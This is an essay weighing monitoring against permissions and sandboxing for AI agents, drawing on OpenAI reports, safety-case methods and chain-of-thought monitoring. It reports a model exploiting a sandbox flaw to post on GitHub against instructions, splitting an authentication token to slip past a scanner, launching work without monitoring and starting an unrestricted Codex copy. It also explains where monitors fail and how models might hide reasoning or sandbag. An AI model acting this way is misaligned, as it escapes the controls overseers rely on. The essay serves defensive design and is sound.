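There is a good case for replacing authorisation and containment with monitoring. Fixed rules block useful work whenever a task develops in a way nobody foresaw, and people respond by granting far more access than the task needs. In practice, the employer may be choosing between a monitor and a set of rules that permits almost everything.

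Rules also can't account for purpose, so they couldn't stop the agent from using the calendar to guess why the worker was meeting HR. A monitor might recognise this. It can also assess tasks that no rule covers, and a company can change what the monitor looks for by rewriting a paragraph of instructions instead of resetting thousands of permissions.

Many hospitals let doctors open any patient's record in an emergency without prior authorisation, and review the access later. This works largely because a doctor who snoops can lose her job. That threat doesn't apply to an AI agent, which could also open a thousand records before anybody reviewed the first.

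### A model that kept trying

The best evidence for relying on monitoring comes from a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI made available to some of its employees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually gave up when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one test, the model competed in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted its entry on GitHub.

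In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to get these private solutions from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

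Each of these steps could pass a rule that checks one action at a time. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of its actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm is false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

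This supports monitoring, though OpenAI gives no numbers and graded the misses itself. It also made other changes at the same time, such as training the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, so the results can't be attributed to the monitor alone.

The monitor also didn't replace the other limits. OpenAI doesn't list the sandbox and permission settings it kept, but the cases the monitor missed suggest some of them. In one replay, the model tried and failed to get into computing environments belonging to other employees. Since the monitor missed this, something else must have kept the model out, presumably the permissions on those environments. In another, the model started a second copy of Codex with a setting that switches off restrictions, so some restrictions must have been in place.

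Better permissions might also have helped protect the private solutions. If the token had given no access to other systems' submissions, the model would have gained nothing by disguising it.

OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and more on alignment (training a model to act as intended) and system-level controls once the model has wider access. Alignment and system-level controls therefore partly replace containment, but OpenAI also says it wants to depend less on any single safeguard.

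### What a substitute would have to do

Monitoring could replace permissions and barriers only if it acted before irreversible harm occurred, covered every action, and failed independently of the agent, and if the agent could not switch it off.

The speedrun shows that a response after publication can come too late. OpenAI quickly closed the model's entry on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak did little harm and probably helped the contest, but taking the page down would have been just as ineffective if an agent had published a list of patients.

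OpenAI's alerts take minutes at best. Under the rules it described in August, its teams then had up to 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false before they were expected to pause the work. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an instruction to stop a job.

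That is a large improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor decides to intervene. Control Room stops the model, but a program that the agent has already started may keep running. The office agent could email the worker's manager about her scan in a second or two.

A monitor could check each action before it runs, as Auto-review does with requests to leave the sandbox. But that check would itself be a form of authorisation, based on a model's judgement instead of a rule. It would also lose some of the benefit of reading long sequences of actions. For example, splitting a piece of text in two looks harmless until the purpose becomes clear, and a monitor that needs to see a pattern has to let the early steps through.

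Monitoring has also had gaps in coverage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run that used tools. The attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation. OpenAI has since widened its coverage, which takes an estimated 20% or so of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. A company under pressure to cut costs might be tempted to monitor less. A file server, by contrast, checks every request as part of serving it.

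Independence is harder to achieve because the agent writes much of what the monitor reads. Suppose somebody sends the worker an email with hidden instructions claiming that the IT department has approved a file transfer. If the claim fools the agent, it may also fool a monitor that reads the same email. The file server doesn't read the email, so the claim has no effect on it.

How well a barrier works also depends partly on the agent, and OpenAI's agents have gotten around barriers the company set. A more capable agent may be better at both finding flaws in a sandbox and misleading a monitor. But it has to find a technical flaw to defeat the sandbox and a convincing excuse to defeat the monitor, so using both is safer than using either alone.

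Monitoring also has to stay on, and OpenAI has found several cases in which its agents launched new work without the monitoring it requires. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that, in response, OpenAI gave auto-review specific instructions to block attempts to disable the monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that falls short.

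Both parts of this remedy are forms of authorisation. Auto-review decides whether to allow an action before it runs, and automatic termination enforces a rule about which work may continue. Since an agent might mislead Auto-review, it would be safer to run the agent from an account that has no right to change the monitoring settings. The agent then couldn't switch the monitor off even if it persuaded Auto-review to approve the change.

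Control Room comes close to this. Each research job has an ID, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that these checks already applied to research on frontier models in early November and would soon apply to the rest. OpenAI also looks continually for models running outside the system.

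According to Raj, OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because requests to the models follow a few uniform routes, while its research code is scattered and changes often. This resembles the reference monitor of 1972, which every request had to pass. OpenAI has in effect built an authorisation system so that its monitors can stop a job reliably. But Control Room decides only whether a job may continue, not whether an agent may open a particular file, so the benefits folder would still need its own permissions.

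### A thousand harmful attempts

In the UK institute's test, a monitor that saw only the agent's actions missed 19% of harmful attempts. If a company dropped permission checks and relied on a monitor with the same miss rate, about 190 of every 1,000 harmful attempts by its agents would go unflagged, with no permission check to block them.

Now suppose a permission check stops 95% of the attempts first, which leaves 50 for the monitor. The number that nobody stops or flags is

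attempts × share that pass the permission check × share of those that the monitor misses

If the two safeguards fail independently, the monitor misses 19% of the 50 attempts that pass the permission check, or about 10. But these attempts may be unusually hard to recognise, because they use access the agent legitimately has. In the UK test, the monitor's miss rate was 51% when it also read the agent's reasoning. At that rate, it would miss about 26 of the 50.

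| Safeguards | Stopped before they happen | Flagged | Neither stopped nor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 0 | 810 | 190 |
| Permission check and monitor, independent failures | 950 | about 40 | about 10 |
| Permission check and monitor, 51% missed | 950 | about 24 | about 26 |

Even if the monitor missed all 50 remaining attempts, the company would be better off with both safeguards than with the monitor alone. The monitor is still worth having, because the permission check alone would let those 50 attempts through unnoticed. A monitor alone would need a miss rate of about 1% to match the best result of the two combined.

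This calculation leaves out several things, most importantly delay. A permission check stops an attempt before it causes harm, but a monitor may flag one only afterwards. If half of the flags came too late, 405 flagged attempts would succeed with the monitor alone, along with the 190 it missed, for a total of 595. With both safeguards, and if their failures were independent, about 30 would succeed.

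The 95% is also invented, and it would be much lower in a company whose staff had approved nearly everything in advance. The two miss rates come from a single simulated test, so another monitor could do much better or worse. The sum counts all harms equally, although one of the ten that get through could be worse than the other 990 together. It also leaves out the legitimate requests that the permission check refuses, which are the main reason for wanting to drop the check.

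Finally, a persistent agent will try repeatedly. If both safeguards are in place and fail independently, each attempt has slightly less than a 1% chance of getting past them. If nobody acted on the refusals and alerts, an agent that tried 100 times would have about a 60% chance of getting past both at least once. If the employer ended the errand after three failed attempts, that chance would be less than 3%. Acting on refusals, as well as recording them, is therefore more important when an agent runs for a long time.

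### What heavier monitoring means for privacy

The more an employer relies on monitoring, the more it has to read. To judge a sequence of actions, a monitor needs the whole sequence, which can cover days or weeks for a long-running agent. If the office agent worked continuously through the week, judging what it did on Friday could require reading Monday's letter from the clinic, a colleague's appraisal and the draft of a redundancy plan.

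The employer also has to keep more data. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's advice to keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which prevents anyone from altering them later. This makes sense for training runs, since an agent could otherwise edit the transcripts to hide what it did. An employer that stored its office agents' transcripts this way would struggle to delete the worker's suspected diagnosis at her request. It could encrypt each sensitive part of a record under its own key and destroy that key to make the part unreadable, but it would first have to identify the sensitive parts.

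OpenAI also recommends live monitoring with high recall, which means catching as many real violations as possible, usually with more false alarms. If permission checks came first, the employer could use a less sensitive monitor, because it would have fewer harmful attempts to catch.

Narrower permissions reduce the amount of private material in an agent's record. If the office agent can't open the shared drive, it can't copy colleagues' insurance numbers from there into its record, and the monitor doesn't have to check what the agent did with them. Some agents' reasoning hardly needs to be read. For an agent that tidies a spreadsheet and has no outside connection, a log of blocked connections may be enough.

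Suppose agents at the worker's company run 10,000 errands a month, and 7,000 of them need no personal files and can't send anything out. The monitor would then read only 3,000 records instead of 10,000. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about three sessions a month instead of ten.

But narrower permissions don't help when the task requires private information. The agent needed the worker's mail and calendar to book the appointment, and an agent that manages her whole inbox has to read nearly everything in it.

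Narrow permissions can lead the security team to read more about the staff if it opens the full record each time an agent is refused. An agent with very little access will be refused many times, mostly for harmless reasons. The employer can avoid the extra reading by sending ordinary refusals to the worker, who already knows what is in her mail, and involving the security team only when the agent keeps trying.

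### What safety cases ask monitoring to prove

A company that combines these safeguards still has to decide whether they are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a method from safety-critical industries called a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context.

For the office agent, one claim in a safety case might be that it won't expose colleagues' insurance numbers. The employer could support this by showing that the agent's account can't open the benefits folder and that a test confirmed this. Another claim might be that the agent won't tell the worker's manager about her health. The employer would have to support this with evidence about how the agent behaves and how many such messages the monitor misses. Writing the argument down would show the employer which of its promises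 depend on the monitor.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that these safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

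OpenAI's guidelines for frontier AI training combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends using models from the training run to attack its own sandboxes, keeping automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, and checking whether models recognise that they are being tested. Monitoring has to detect harmful actions during the run, alert someone on call, and pause the run before it does harm. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

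Under this proposal, monitoring has to work quickly and miss little, but the argument doesn't have to rest on it alone. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. These incentives are useful, but everyone with a veto would work for the company that wants to finish the run. The guidelines cover only training, so an employer couldn't rely on them to justify how it uses an office agent.

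Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, asks much more of monitoring. He starts from the fact that developers have mostly argued that their models are unable to cause a catastrophe. As models become more capable, that argument will fail, and developers will need to show that something would stop a dangerous model or that it would reliably choose not to do harm. He proposes an argument in two parts:

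1. The model can't cause a catastrophe without using its chain of thought.
2. If it uses its chain of thought to work out how to cause one, the monitor will catch it.

To test the first claim, a developer takes away the model's chain of thought and measures what it can still do. This is hard to measure accurately because the model might reason in its answer instead, which would make it look more capable without the chain of thought than it is. The test can also make the model look too weak, because some models benefit from producing meaningless filler text that allows extra internal computation, and a model might also do badly on purpose.

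To test the second claim, the developer gives the model every kind of help a prompt can provide in hiding its reasoning, including an explanation of how the monitor works. Schulz argues that the test must be this severe because a widely used model will probably come across such advice anyway, for instance in published research on monitoring. If any prompt enables the model to evade the monitor, the argument fails.

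Passing this test isn't enough, because models can learn to evade a monitor completely if developers train them against it for long enough. The developer must also show that the model's ordinary training didn't put similar pressure on its reasoning, and nobody yet has a rigorous way to compare the two kinds of training.

The argument doesn't require a fully faithful chain of thought. The chain of thought can contain irrelevant or inaccurate explanations, as long as the model can't do dangerous reasoning without the monitor noticing.

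A long plan also gives the monitor more than one chance to catch it. If a plan needed five incriminating passages and the monitor independently missed each with a probability of 19%, it would miss all five in only about one in 4,000 plans. But the misses may not be independent, because an excuse that gets one passage past the monitor will probably work for others. If the five judgements always agreed, the monitor would miss 19% of plans, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in 4,000 to 19%.

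The first claim has become harder to make since 2025, as GPT-6 Astra's ability to do maths without written steps suggests. A developer would have to repeat the test for each new model and each kind of danger.

The first claim fails for the office agent, because the agent can open a folder without writing anything about it. Schulz's argument concerns catastrophes, and a leaked insurance number isn't one, but his approach to such gaps applies here too. He writes that if a model could cause harm without reasoning that a monitor can read, the developer needs a separate argument that doesn't rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. The employer could make that argument for the benefits spreadsheet by showing that the agent doesn't have permission to open it.
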